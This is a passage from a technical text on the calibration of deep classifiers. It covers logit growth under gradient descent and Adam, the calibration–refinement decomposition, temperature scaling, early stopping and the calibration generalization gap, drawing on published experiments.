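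Most of the gain in accuracy came early. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 9.1% by epoch 400, when the network still got a few training labels wrong. It fell by only another 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs. If the validation set was the usual 10,000 test photographs, 0.2 points is 20 photographs, which could easily be chance. The table is therefore good evidence that the validation loss can keep rising without harming accuracy, but weak evidence that training past zero error improves accuracy.

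The validation loss also began to rise before the training error reached zero, and the two-class example suggests why. If a share $e$ of the predictions is wrong and all scores have the same size $s$, the loss is lowest at $s = \ln((1-e)/e)$. At epoch 200, the training error of 0.6% gives $s = 5.1$, while the validation error of 11.1% gives $s = 2.1$. These values are only a rough guide for a network with ten classes and scores of many sizes, but they show that the scores that minimise the training loss can be too large for new data once training error is well below test error. As training error falls to zero, the size that minimises the training loss grows to infinity.

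Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, examined which examples cause the rise. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 150 and 250. At every epoch they computed the cross-entropy separately for the test images the network classified correctly and for those it got wrong.

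After epoch 150, the average test cross-entropy rose markedly. This rise came only from the misclassified images, since cross-entropy kept falling for the correctly classified ones. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many classes and low when they are concentrated on one. It fell throughout training for both groups of test images, so the network was becoming more confident even in its wrong predictions, as in the two-class example. The network had reached 100% training accuracy by epoch 300, but over the next 50 epochs it still moved more training images into the highest confidence bin.

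Mukhoti and colleagues then used a validation set to pick the best epoch by each of three criteria, and measured the test error and ECE at those epochs.

| Epoch | Reason for choosing it | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | Lowest validation ECE | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| 153 | Lowest validation cross-entropy | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| 344 | Lowest validation error | 5.00% | 4.46% |
| 350 | End of training | 4.95% | 4.35% |

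At the end of training the ECE was 4.35%, close to the error rate of 4.95%, which is the highest ECE an overconfident classifier can have. The network was more than 99% confident on about 96% of the test images, and 3.3% of those predictions were wrong. They made up nearly two thirds of all its mistakes.

Much of this overconfidence comes from the scale of the logits. Dividing them by a temperature of 2.5 lowered the ECE from 4.35% to 1.35% and the test cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.20. Mukhoti and colleagues call the underlying process "weight magnification". They tested the idea by training with focal loss, which weakens the pressure to raise confidence on examples the network already fits well. The last layer's weights ended up smaller than with cross-entropy, and the ECE was lower.

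The table also shows that stopping early, at epoch 151, would have kept the ECE below 2%, but the network would have made about 240 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. As in the run of Guo and colleagues, the cuts in the learning rate may account for some of the accuracy gained by training longer. Soudry and colleagues advise against stopping when the validation loss starts to rise and recommend watching the validation error instead. This is sensible if only the predicted class matters, but anyone who uses the probabilities would have to correct them after training.

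### What the theorem leaves out

Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to a linear classifier. It also covers a deep network in which gradient descent trains only one layer, if the training loss goes to zero and the hidden units (the network's intermediate values) eventually stop switching on and off for the training examples. The output is then a linear function of the trained weights. In most training runs, all the layers change together, so the inputs to the last layer keep changing.

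The data must also be separable, meaning that some choice of weights gets every label right. A linear classifier with at least as many weights as training examples can almost always separate them, whatever the labels are, so overparameterised models usually meet this condition. If the data aren't separable, the training loss usually has its minimum at finite weights, and the weights stop growing. The model can still be overconfident in that case, as in the logistic regression that Bai and colleagues studied, so endlessly growing weights can't be the only cause.

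A further limit is that the theorem describes what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity. In *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, Schliserman and Koren (2022) asked what happens after a realistic number of steps, $T$, with $n$ training examples. They assumed that the whole population is separable, including all future examples, and that a weight vector of length 1 gives every example a score of at least $\gamma$ on the correct side. The expected test loss is then at most of the order of

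$$\frac{\ln^2 T}{\gamma^2 T} + \frac{\ln^2 T}{\gamma^2 n}$$

With enough data, this bound becomes small and stays small unless $T$ is exponentially large. Schliserman and Koren conclude that the logarithmic rise affects only the very late stages of training.

In the two CIFAR-10 runs, however, the loss on new data rose after 50 to 150 epochs. The two findings are compatible because the logarithmic growth is multiplied by the rate and severity of the mistakes. If the population is cleanly separable and the training set is large, mistakes are rare, and even large scores add little to the average loss. In the two-class example, if the error rate were 0.1% instead of 10%, scores of size 10 would give a test loss of 0.01. Large scores add more to the loss when an image classifier gets 5 to 10% of new photographs wrong, or when a classifier's test labels are noisy.

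### Deep networks

In most deep networks, gradient descent changes every layer at once. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the linear result to homogeneous networks, a large class of such networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by any positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers, if their hidden units output $\max(z, 0)$ and they have no bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums).

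Because longer weight vectors give larger scores, Lyu and Li studied the normalised margin, which is the smallest score in favour of the correct class across the training set, divided by the $L$th power of the weight vector's length. They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee zero training error, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The length of the weight vector grows like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, but the scores are proportional to its $L$th power, so they still grow like $\ln t$, as in a linear classifier. A small increase in the weights can therefore change confidence a lot. In a ten-layer network of this kind, increasing every weight by only 7% doubles all the scores.

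A linear classifier's weights settle in the one direction with the largest margin. For a deep network, Lyu and Li proved only that any direction the weights settle in satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum (a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). Such a point need not have the largest margin, just as a function's slope can be zero at a point that isn't its highest. They note that it is easy to construct examples in which gradient descent doesn't reach the largest margin. This weakens the explanation of which classifier training finds, and therefore of its accuracy, but the scores grow whether or not the margin is the largest possible.

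Lyu and Li also tested the effect of the learning rate, using convolutional networks and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin rose very slowly over 10,000 epochs. They then increased the learning rate as the training loss fell, to make up for the shrinking gradient, and after 9,000 epochs the loss was below $10^{-800}$. A loss that small requires the logit of the true class to exceed every other logit by more than 1,800 on every training image. The $\ln t$ rate therefore describes gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and other schedules can raise confidence much faster.

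Many newer networks are not homogeneous. The shortcuts in a ResNet, for example, add values that have passed through different numbers of layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for networks that are close to homogeneous when the weights are large, including many with shortcuts or other kinds of hidden unit. The results apply only after the training loss falls below a threshold, which is lower than for homogeneous networks and depends on how far the network is from homogeneous. The weights then grow and the training loss falls at the same rates as in the homogeneous case, and the direction of the weights converges.

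### Adam

Developers train most language models with Adam or a variant of it, which can change both the direction and the speed of the weights' growth. Under gradient descent, the steps shrink as the scores grow, because the gradient shrinks. Adam largely cancels this effect by dividing each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient.

Soudry and colleagues had noticed that Adam did not reach the maximum-margin direction on a small data set, even after two million epochs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) identifies the direction it takes instead, for linear classifiers and learning rates that shrink to zero. Adam also maximizes a margin, which is the smallest score relative to the size of the weight vector, but it has a different measure of size. For gradient descent, size is the Euclidean length, and for Adam it is the largest single weight. Gronich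 and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this result to deep homogeneous networks with smooth hidden units, if the learning rate shrinks fast enough and the direction of the weights converges. They obtained a similar result for Muon, a newer training algorithm, with a third measure of size.

These results assume that every training step uses the whole training set, but practical training uses small batches, which can change the solution it reaches. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step can lose its preference for the largest-weight margin, and on some data it converges to the same solution as gradient descent.

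The learning rate also matters. Gronich and Vardi (2026) studied constant and slowly shrinking learning rates, which are common in practice, in *Watch Your Step*. For deep linear networks with more than two layers and a constant learning rate, they found no single margin of the usual kind that Adam maximises. The direction the weights settle in can depend on their starting values.

The same paper has a result about how fast scores grow, which matters more for confidence. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and a setting called $\beta_2$ controls how slowly old values fade from it. For constant and slowly shrinking learning rates, Gronich and Vardi proved that minus the logarithm of the training loss grows by about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\beta_2$ per step. When scores are large, this quantity is close to the smallest score on the correct side, so even the hardest training example's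 score grows linearly. A rough explanation is that the running average can't fall faster than old gradients fade. If the gradients shrink faster than the square root of this average, the steps become small and the loss falls more slowly.

With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the score grows by about 0.0005 per step, so it reaches 10 after 20,000 steps and 100 after 200,000, ignoring constants and the early part of training. For gradient descent, the score grows like $\ln t$, which is 9.9 and 12.2 at the same steps. The two methods could be about equally confident after a short run and very different after a long one. The proof concerns the training loss, and the test loss would rise with the score only if the scores of misclassified test examples grew at a similar pace.

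In practice, Adam would not do this forever, because it includes a small stability constant, $10^{-8}$ by default in the software library PyTorch, to prevent division by zero. Gronich and Vardi left this constant out, as did most earlier proofs. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, kept it and found two phases. At first, while the gradients are much larger than the constant, the classifier comes close to the largest margin in Adam's sense. Once the gradients are much smaller, the steps become proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent, and the weights slowly turn towards the Euclidean maximum-margin direction.

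This second phase comes too late to prevent overconfidence. In the two-class case, an example's contribution to the gradient falls to $10^{-8}$ when its score is about 18, and by then its confidence is within about $10^{-8}$ of 1. The remaining turn takes far longer. If the learning rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the number of steps in the first phase scales with the square of the logarithm of $10^8$, while the number needed to reach a given Euclidean margin scales with a power of $10^8$ itself. Fan and Szepesvári found that this late turn can make predictions on new data better or worse, depending on the data, so accuracy can also decline after the training error has reached zero.

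Weight decay stops the growth. Gronich and Vardi cite Xie and Li's result that if the weights converge under AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing training loss under a fixed limit on the largest weight. This limits the logits too, but their limit depends on the strength of the weight decay, and the result gives no reason to expect calibrated confidence there.

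## Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

Cross-entropy may be high because the probabilities are poorly calibrated or because the outputs separate the classes poorly. A correction after training can fix only the first problem. Measuring the two parts of the loss separately shows how much of a rise in test loss comes from the growing weights and how much from a worse classifier.

### The decomposition

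Take all the inputs to which a classifier assigns the same list of probabilities $q$, and let $c$ be the true class frequencies among them. The expected cross-entropy on this group is

$$-\sum_k c_k \ln q_k = \sum_k c_k \ln \frac{c_k}{q_k} + \Bigl(-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k\Bigr)$$

The first term is zero only if $q = c$, and its average over all groups is the calibration error. The second term is the entropy of $c$, which is high if the group mixes several classes and zero if it contains only one. Its average is the refinement error. This calibration error is part of the loss, so its values differ from those of ECE.

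For the ten invented predictions in the first section, halving the logits lowered the cross-entropy from 0.673 to 0.607. If these predictions were the whole population, the refinement error would be 0.607 and the calibration error 0.066. Doubling the logits would raise the calibration error to 0.428 and leave the refinement error at 0.607.

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders introduced this split in 1963 for the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Jochen Bröcker extended it to all proper losses in 2009. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, gave both terms a more practical meaning. Let $f$ be the classifier, let its risk be its expected loss on new data, and let $g$ be any function that turns the classifier's probabilities into new ones. They proved that

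$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

Here $g \circ f$ means applying $f$ first and then $g$. Refinement error is the lowest risk achievable by post-processing the model's outputs, and calibration error is the rest of the model's risk. Because $g$ takes only $q$ as input, it must return the same output for every example in a group. Since the loss is proper, the best output is the group's true frequencies $c$, and the remaining expected loss is their entropy.

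Post-processing can therefore never lower the refinement error, and reversible transformations, such as temperature scaling, leave it unchanged. Like classification error, refinement error isn't affected by overconfidence, but it contains more information because it depends on all the predicted probabilities, not just the predicted class. Part of it is irreducible, since even the true probabilities have some entropy. The rest, the grouping loss, arises when the model gives the same output to inputs with different true probabilities, like the two subgroups of patients who both received a cancer risk of 0.6.

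The theorem also suggests a way to estimate both errors without bins, even for many classes. We can fit a correction $g$ on validation data, then take the remaining loss as the refinement error and the reduction in loss as the calibration error. The set of allowed corrections has to be small, because a flexible enough $g$ could memorise the validation labels and make the refinement error look like zero. But if the set is too small, some calibration error remains and is counted as refinement error.

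### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is one of the smallest useful sets of corrections, because it has only one number to fit, the temperature $T$. The usual choice is the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data. With $\beta = 1/T$, the loss on an example with logits $z_k$ and true class $y$, and its derivative, are

$$-\beta z_y + \ln\sum_k e^{\beta z_k}, \qquad \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

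The derivative compares the expected logit under the model's own probabilities $p_k$ with the logit of the true class. If a network is overconfident, the expected logit is larger on average, so lowering $\beta$ (raising $T$) reduces the loss. At the best temperature the two averages are equal. The loss is convex in $\beta$, so any local minimum is also a global one, and Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in about ten iterations. Berta and colleagues found that some existing programs still stopped at a poor temperature, and wrote one that searches for the point where the derivative is zero.

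Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones. The table gives ECE in per cent, with 15 bins.

| Data | Network (layers) | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet (110) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
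| CIFAR-100 | LeNet (5) | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet (110) | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | ResNet (152) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | – |
| 200 bird species | ResNet (50) | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| News, 20 categories | Text network (3) | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | Text network (3) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |

After temperature scaling, the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet was low enough to be due to chance. On the 20 news categories, the ECE was still above the roughly 2.2% that chance could account for, so some real miscalibration remained. The Reuters network was already close to calibrated before scaling.

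Matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 validation images to fit them, so it overfitted and made calibration much worse. On ImageNet it did not converge. Vector scaling can correct each class differently, but it learned almost identical multipliers, which made it nearly the same as temperature scaling. This is good evidence that the miscalibration in these networks came mostly from the scale of the logits, at least for the predicted class, which is all that ECE tests.

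The CIFAR-100 ResNet's cross-entropy fell from 1.50 to 1.04, so at least 0.46 of the original loss was calibration error. The remaining 1.04 is an estimate of the refinement error.

### Two Gaussian classes

Berta and colleagues also studied a simple model in which one can calculate both errors exactly. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ for one class, mean $-\mu$ for the other and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for both. The true log-odds of the first class are then a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w^* = 2\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ uses $w^\top x$ as its score. Two quantities determine how well it does:

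$$\|w\| = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}, \qquad a = \frac{w^\top \Sigma w^*}{\|w\|}$$

The norm $\|w\|$ is the standard deviation of the score within each class. It equals the ordinary length of $w$ if the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The alignment $a$ depends only on the direction of $w$ and is largest when $w$ and $w^*$ point in the same direction.

For inputs of the first class, the score has mean $w^\top\mu = a\|w\|/2$ and standard deviation $\|w\|$. The classifier makes a mistake if the score is negative, which means falling $a/2$ standard deviations below the mean. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

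$$\text{error} = \Phi(-a/2)$$

To find the correct confidence, compare how likely a score $s$ is under the two classes. The two distributions of scores have means $\pm a\|w\|/2$ and the same variance $\|w\|^2$, so the true log-odds given $s$ are

$$\frac{2 \times (a\|w\|/2) \times s}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{a}{\|w\|}\, s$$

The classifier's predicted log-odds are $s$, so it is calibrated if $\|w\| = a$, overconfident if $\|w\| > a$, and underconfident if $\|w\| < a$. Dividing $s$ by the temperature $T = \|w\|/a$ removes the calibration error completely.

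An error of 10% requires $a/2 = 1.28$, so $a = 2.56$. If training has increased the norm to 10, the correct temperature is 10/2.56, or about 3.9. Without this correction, a score of 5 gives a confidence of 0.993, but only 78% of such predictions are right. The next table varies the norm and keeps the direction fixed.

| Norm $\|w\|$ | Temperature needed | Cross-entropy | Refinement error | Calibration error |
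|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2.56 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3.90 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

All four classifiers make the same mistakes. At a norm of 10, more than half of the loss is calibration error, and dividing the scores by 3.9 would remove it. Nothing in the model ties the norm to the alignment. A training method that keeps increasing the norm will therefore eventually exceed the calibrated value unless the alignment increases enough to match, and the alignment can't exceed $\|w^*\|$.

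Temperature scaling works perfectly here because the model assumes two equally common classes whose scores follow Gaussian distributions of equal width. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset, and with more than two classes it may need a matrix. A real network's scores may not follow these distributions, so the model shows that overconfidence can be purely a matter of scale, without showing that it always is.

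### Choosing when to stop training

A common practice is to save the network after every epoch and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement parts of that loss while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using temperature scaling to estimate them. Calibration error reached its minimum early, while refinement error kept falling. The validation loss was lowest between the two minima, when calibration error began to rise faster than refinement error fell, so the version with the lowest loss minimized neither error. They trained without weight decay to make the effect stronger, so the gap between the minima would probably be smaller in ordinary training.

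Since temperature scaling can remove much of the calibration error afterwards, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss *after* temperature scaling. They tested this with weight decay and data augmentation, training two kinds of network ten times each on three image collections, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives averages on test data, with temperature scaling applied to every final network.

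| Data | Network | Cross-entropy: chosen by loss | Cross-entropy: chosen by scaled loss | Accuracy: chosen by loss | Accuracy: chosen by scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
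| SVHN | ResNet | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The loss fell by 2 to 4% on the two CIFAR collections and by almost nothing on SVHN. Only the reductions on CIFAR-100 are clearly larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 hardly changed, so the later epochs had better probabilities without better predicted classes. Choosing the epoch by validation accuracy gave CIFAR-100 losses of 1.001 for the ResNet and 0.791 for the Wide ResNet, both higher than when the epoch was chosen by scaled loss.

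Berta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 196 tabular datasets, such as customer records or measurements, using two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by scaled loss lowered the test loss in most cases. The results on smaller datasets were too noisy to favour either rule, probably because a small validation set makes the temperature and the chosen epoch unreliable. On average, training stopped earliest when chosen by unscaled loss, and later when chosen by scaled loss or accuracy. The pattern also held for XGBoost, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

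Calibration and refinement error also reach their minima at different points in logistic regression. Berta and colleagues calculated both errors at every strength of a penalty on large weights, using the two-Gaussian data with many inputs. Weakening the penalty has a similar effect to training for longer. With half as many inputs as examples and a best possible error of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then rescaling the weights lowers the cross-entropy by 2%. In other cases the reduction reaches 25%. Calibration error nearly always reaches its minimum first when all inputs are about equally informative, as in the image networks. If only a few inputs are informative, refinement error reaches its minimum first, and training for longer then makes the classifier worse at separating the classes while its calibration is still improving.

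### When post-processing changes which model is best

*Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the loss can be lowest at a later epoch after post-processing than before it, though the paper did not connect this with refinement error. A post-hoc reversal occurs when one model is worse than another before post-processing but better after it. The paper covers temperature scaling and two kinds of averaging. Ensembling averages the logits of several separately trained networks, and stochastic weight averaging averages the weights of one network at the end of each epoch.

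Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by human annotators, in versions with different shares of wrong labels, up to about 40%. In the noisiest version, the test error of a single ResNet was lowest around epoch 5, but that of an ensemble of weight-averaged networks was lowest around epoch 60. Someone who chose the epoch by a single network's test error and averaged afterwards would have stopped training far too early.

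The table compares that order with choosing the epoch after post-processing, which here means weight averaging followed by temperature scaling. The test labels contain the same kind of noise as the training labels, so the error rates are high. The satellite photographs show 62 kinds of land use.

| Data | Test error: chosen before | Test error: chosen after | Test loss: chosen before | Test loss: chosen after |
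|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 9.09% | 9.10% | 0.269 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10, about 17% wrong | 27.13% | 24.84% | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, about 40% wrong | 46.12% | 44.14% | 1.483 | 1.443 |
| Satellite photographs | 42.69% | 39.92% | 1.627 | 1.554 |

With the original labels the error did not fall, but with noisy labels it fell by two to three percentage points. This drop must be due to averaging, not temperature scaling. Averaging combines several versions of a network, so it can also lower the refinement error. Ranjan and colleagues found that the network's predictions on mislabelled training photographs changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as those on correctly labelled ones. Averaging cancels much of the unstable influence of the wrong labels and keeps what the network has learned from the correct ones.

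Temperature scaling removed part of the reversal in the loss. In the noisiest version, the fitted temperature rose during training, as one would expect if the logits were growing faster than the network's ability to separate the classes. After scaling, the loss followed the classification error much more closely.

Ranjan and colleagues saw similar reversals when they trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, to follow instructions. Between the first and second epochs, the single model's loss and error rose, while those of the averaged and scaled models fell. Predicting the next word resembles learning from noisy labels, because several words may be acceptable but the text contains only one.

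### Is overconfidence only a matter of scale?

The ECE results of Guo and colleagues suggest that it mostly is. The main theoretical argument against this concerns data with overlapping classes, where the same input could belong to more than one class. It starts from an experiment by Chidambaram and Ge (2023) in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*. They trained five kinds of image network on 5,000 photographs until the networks made no training errors. For each training photograph, they measured the distance to the nearest photograph with a different label. They then moved part of that distance from the original photograph in 500 random directions and recorded the network's probability for the original class.

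The average probability stayed close to 1 up to 0.2 or 0.3 of the distance for all five kinds of network and all the collections they tried, even when the labels were random. Fitting the training labels had therefore made the networks nearly certain in whole neighbourhoods around the training photographs. If a new example of another class falls into one of these neighbourhoods, the network will misclassify it with very high confidence.

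It is less clear how often this happens with real photographs. The neighbourhood is defined to contain no training photograph with another label, and a test photograph of another class will rarely fall inside it unless the classes overlap. Moving in a random direction mostly adds noise to a photograph rather than turning it into another realistic one.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that temperature scaling can work poorly when classes do overlap. Suppose there are 100 classes, and in some region half of the inputs belong to class A and half to class B. Near a training example of class A, the network gives A a high logit and the other 99 classes the same low one. Raising the temperature moves probability from A equally to the other 99 classes, so the best temperature for this region gives A a probability of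 0.5 and B only 0.005. The cross-entropy is then 2.99, while the true probabilities of one half each would give 0.69.

With $k$ classes, the excess loss in this example is $\tfrac12\ln(k-1)$, which is zero for two classes and grows without limit as classes are added. The theorem covers networks that fit every training label with a clear margin, give all the wrong classes similar logits, and have logits that change little around enough of the training examples. Even with a temperature chosen using the true distribution, their average excess loss is at least of order $\ln k$ times the share of inputs in overlapping regions. Assigning every class equal probability also gives an excess loss of order $\ln k$, so in this limited sense the scaled network is no better than guessing.

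The paper's experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. On two heavily overlapping Gaussian classes, the paper reports a test loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would give both classes a probability of one half and a loss of only 0.69, so the temperature used can't have been close to the best one. On the image datasets, scaling lowered the loss by about 9% in all nine settings, from clean labels to 50% label noise. A temperature of about 1.1 in every setting would have this effect, which suggests that the search for the best temperature stopped too early. The experiments therefore don't show how much miscalibration would remain at a well-chosen temperature.

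The theorem is compatible with the low ECE values after temperature scaling. In the example with 100 classes, A has a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so top-label calibration is perfect and all the error is in the probabilities of the other classes. Chidambaram and Ge also measure the distance to each input's true probabilities, which includes some refinement error. If the network gives the same output inside and outside the overlap, no post-processing can distinguish the two regions.

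The result assumes that all wrong classes have similar logits, and how far it applies to a real network depends largely on that assumption. A network that has learned that some dogs look like cats may give "cat" a higher logit than "truck" on a photograph of a dog, and temperature scaling would preserve that difference. If the network lacks this information, a correction could still supply it by learning which classes tend to overlap, but it would need separate parameters for pairs of classes. Matrix scaling has these parameters, but with 100 classes it overfitted Guo and colleagues' 5,000 validation images.

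## Why calibration on the training set fails to carry over

Anyone who uses temperature scaling has to choose the temperature on held-out data. A network that fits every training label is always right on its training data, so near-certainty is justified there, and minimizing training loss would push the temperature as close to zero as possible. The overconfidence shows only on new data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) bases an account of miscalibration on this difference between training data and new data.

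### The calibration gap and the error gap

They start from an inequality that holds for any network:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The equation is useful because Carrell and colleagues found a pattern in each term on its right side. The training ECE stayed close to zero throughout training, even while the network got many training labels wrong. The difference between test and training ECE, which they call the calibration generalization gap, was never larger than the difference between test and training error. These findings imply that a network with about the same error rate on new data as on its training data is nearly calibrated, whatever its architecture.

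A short calculation shows why the error gap is a natural limit. Suppose a network is calibrated on its training data and overconfident at every confidence level on new data. Its mean training confidence then equals its training accuracy, and its test ECE is its mean test confidence minus its test accuracy. Combining the two gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} = (\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}) - (\text{conf}_{\text{train}} - \text{conf}_{\text{test}})$$

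The calibration gap therefore stays below the error gap as long as the network is, on average, no more confident on new images than on its training images. It would be odd for a network to be more confident on images it had not seen. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, training accuracy was 100%, test error was 4.95% and test ECE was 4.35%, so the network was only about 0.6 percentage points less confident on new images than on its training images.

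### Reused images against fresh ones

To vary the error gap without changing the network, Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so they used CIFAR-5m, a collection of about six million synthetic images. Its creators sampled the images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labeled them with a large classifier. The main experiments used only the images of cars and trucks.

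The researchers trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on these images in two ways. One network went through the same 10,000 images 100 times. The other got 10,000 fresh images in each of 100 rounds, so it trained on a million images once each. Only the first network had the chance to memorise its training set. Neither used data augmentation, and the researchers tested both on 10,000 held-out images.

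With reused images, test ECE at first fell along with test error. After 608 training steps, the network still made many mistakes but was well calibrated. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose. By step 992, the network made most of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more. By step 4,032, training error and training ECE were approaching zero, and test ECE was close to test error. With fresh images, test ECE followed the same path for about the first 500 steps but then went to zero.

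Accuracy alone can't explain the difference. Carrell and colleagues fully trained eight networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 reused images, and compared them with the fresh-image network at points in its training when its test error was similar. The final ECE of the networks trained on reused images rose roughly in proportion to their test error, while the fresh-image network's ECE stayed at or below 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

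The calibration gap also stayed below the error gap in the other architectures tested, including ResNets, DenseNets and AlexNet, and in a ten-class version with 25,000 images. But all of these tests used the same synthetic collection.

### ECE after endless training

Both regularities hold almost automatically at the end of a very long training run. As in the earlier two-class example, ECE approaches the error rate in any network whose logits keep growing, because the confidence in nearly every prediction goes to 1 while accuracy stays at one minus the error rate. Test ECE therefore approaches the test error, and training ECE approaches zero because the training error is zero. The calibration gap and the error gap end up equal, and longer training can then improve calibration only by reducing the number of mistakes.

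Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, worked out how small training ECE must be once a network gets every training example right. Accuracy is then 100% in every bin, so ECE is simply the average of one minus the confidence. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the logit of its true class minus the largest other logit. With $K$ classes,

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\text{average of } e^{-m} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} \;\le\; (K-1)\,\text{average of } e^{-m}$$

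If there are ten classes and every training margin is 10, training ECE is at most 0.0004. Test ECE has no such guarantee, because misclassified test examples have negative margins and nothing in training raises them.

Late training is therefore weak evidence for Carrell and colleagues' account, since almost any network that fits its training set perfectly would end up well calibrated on it. The middle of training is more informative, because the network still misclassifies some training images but its confidence on the training set already roughly matches its accuracy.

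### Exceptions

Carrell and colleagues present both findings as empirical regularities and say that neither always holds. They could not yet define which networks count as typical or how close to zero is close enough.

Morosini and colleagues also found an exception in the middle of training, when training ECE was not near zero. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with several training algorithms and learning rates. Training ECE started small, rose and then fell again. When they used squared error instead of cross-entropy, training ECE rose and stayed high because the network was underconfident. Their results with Muon fit the original account better, because training ECE dropped to nearly zero while test ECE remained high.

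Training methods that protect privacy are a clearer exception. Differentially private training limits how much anyone can learn about a single training example from the finished model. It caps, or clips, the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports large ECE on both the training and the test data for a language model trained this way to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Its test ECE was 0.149, compared with 0.028 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 85% instead of 91%. The poor calibration is unexpected because such a model can't memorise much. In a similar text task, removing the clipping but keeping the noise greatly reduced ECE.

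Clipping can cause overconfidence because it weakens the influence of confident mistakes. In the earlier example, a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time and has the same confidence $c$ in every prediction. Under cross-entropy, each correct example pulls the scores up with a force of $1-c$, and each mistake pulls them down with a force of $c$. The forces balance when $0.9(1-c) = 0.1c$, which gives the calibrated value, $c = 0.9$. If clipping caps each force at 0.1, they balance when $0.9(1-c) = 0.1 \times 0.1$, and the confidence rises to 0.989. Calibration on the training set therefore depends on the training method minimising a proper loss.

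### When no simple correction can lower the loss

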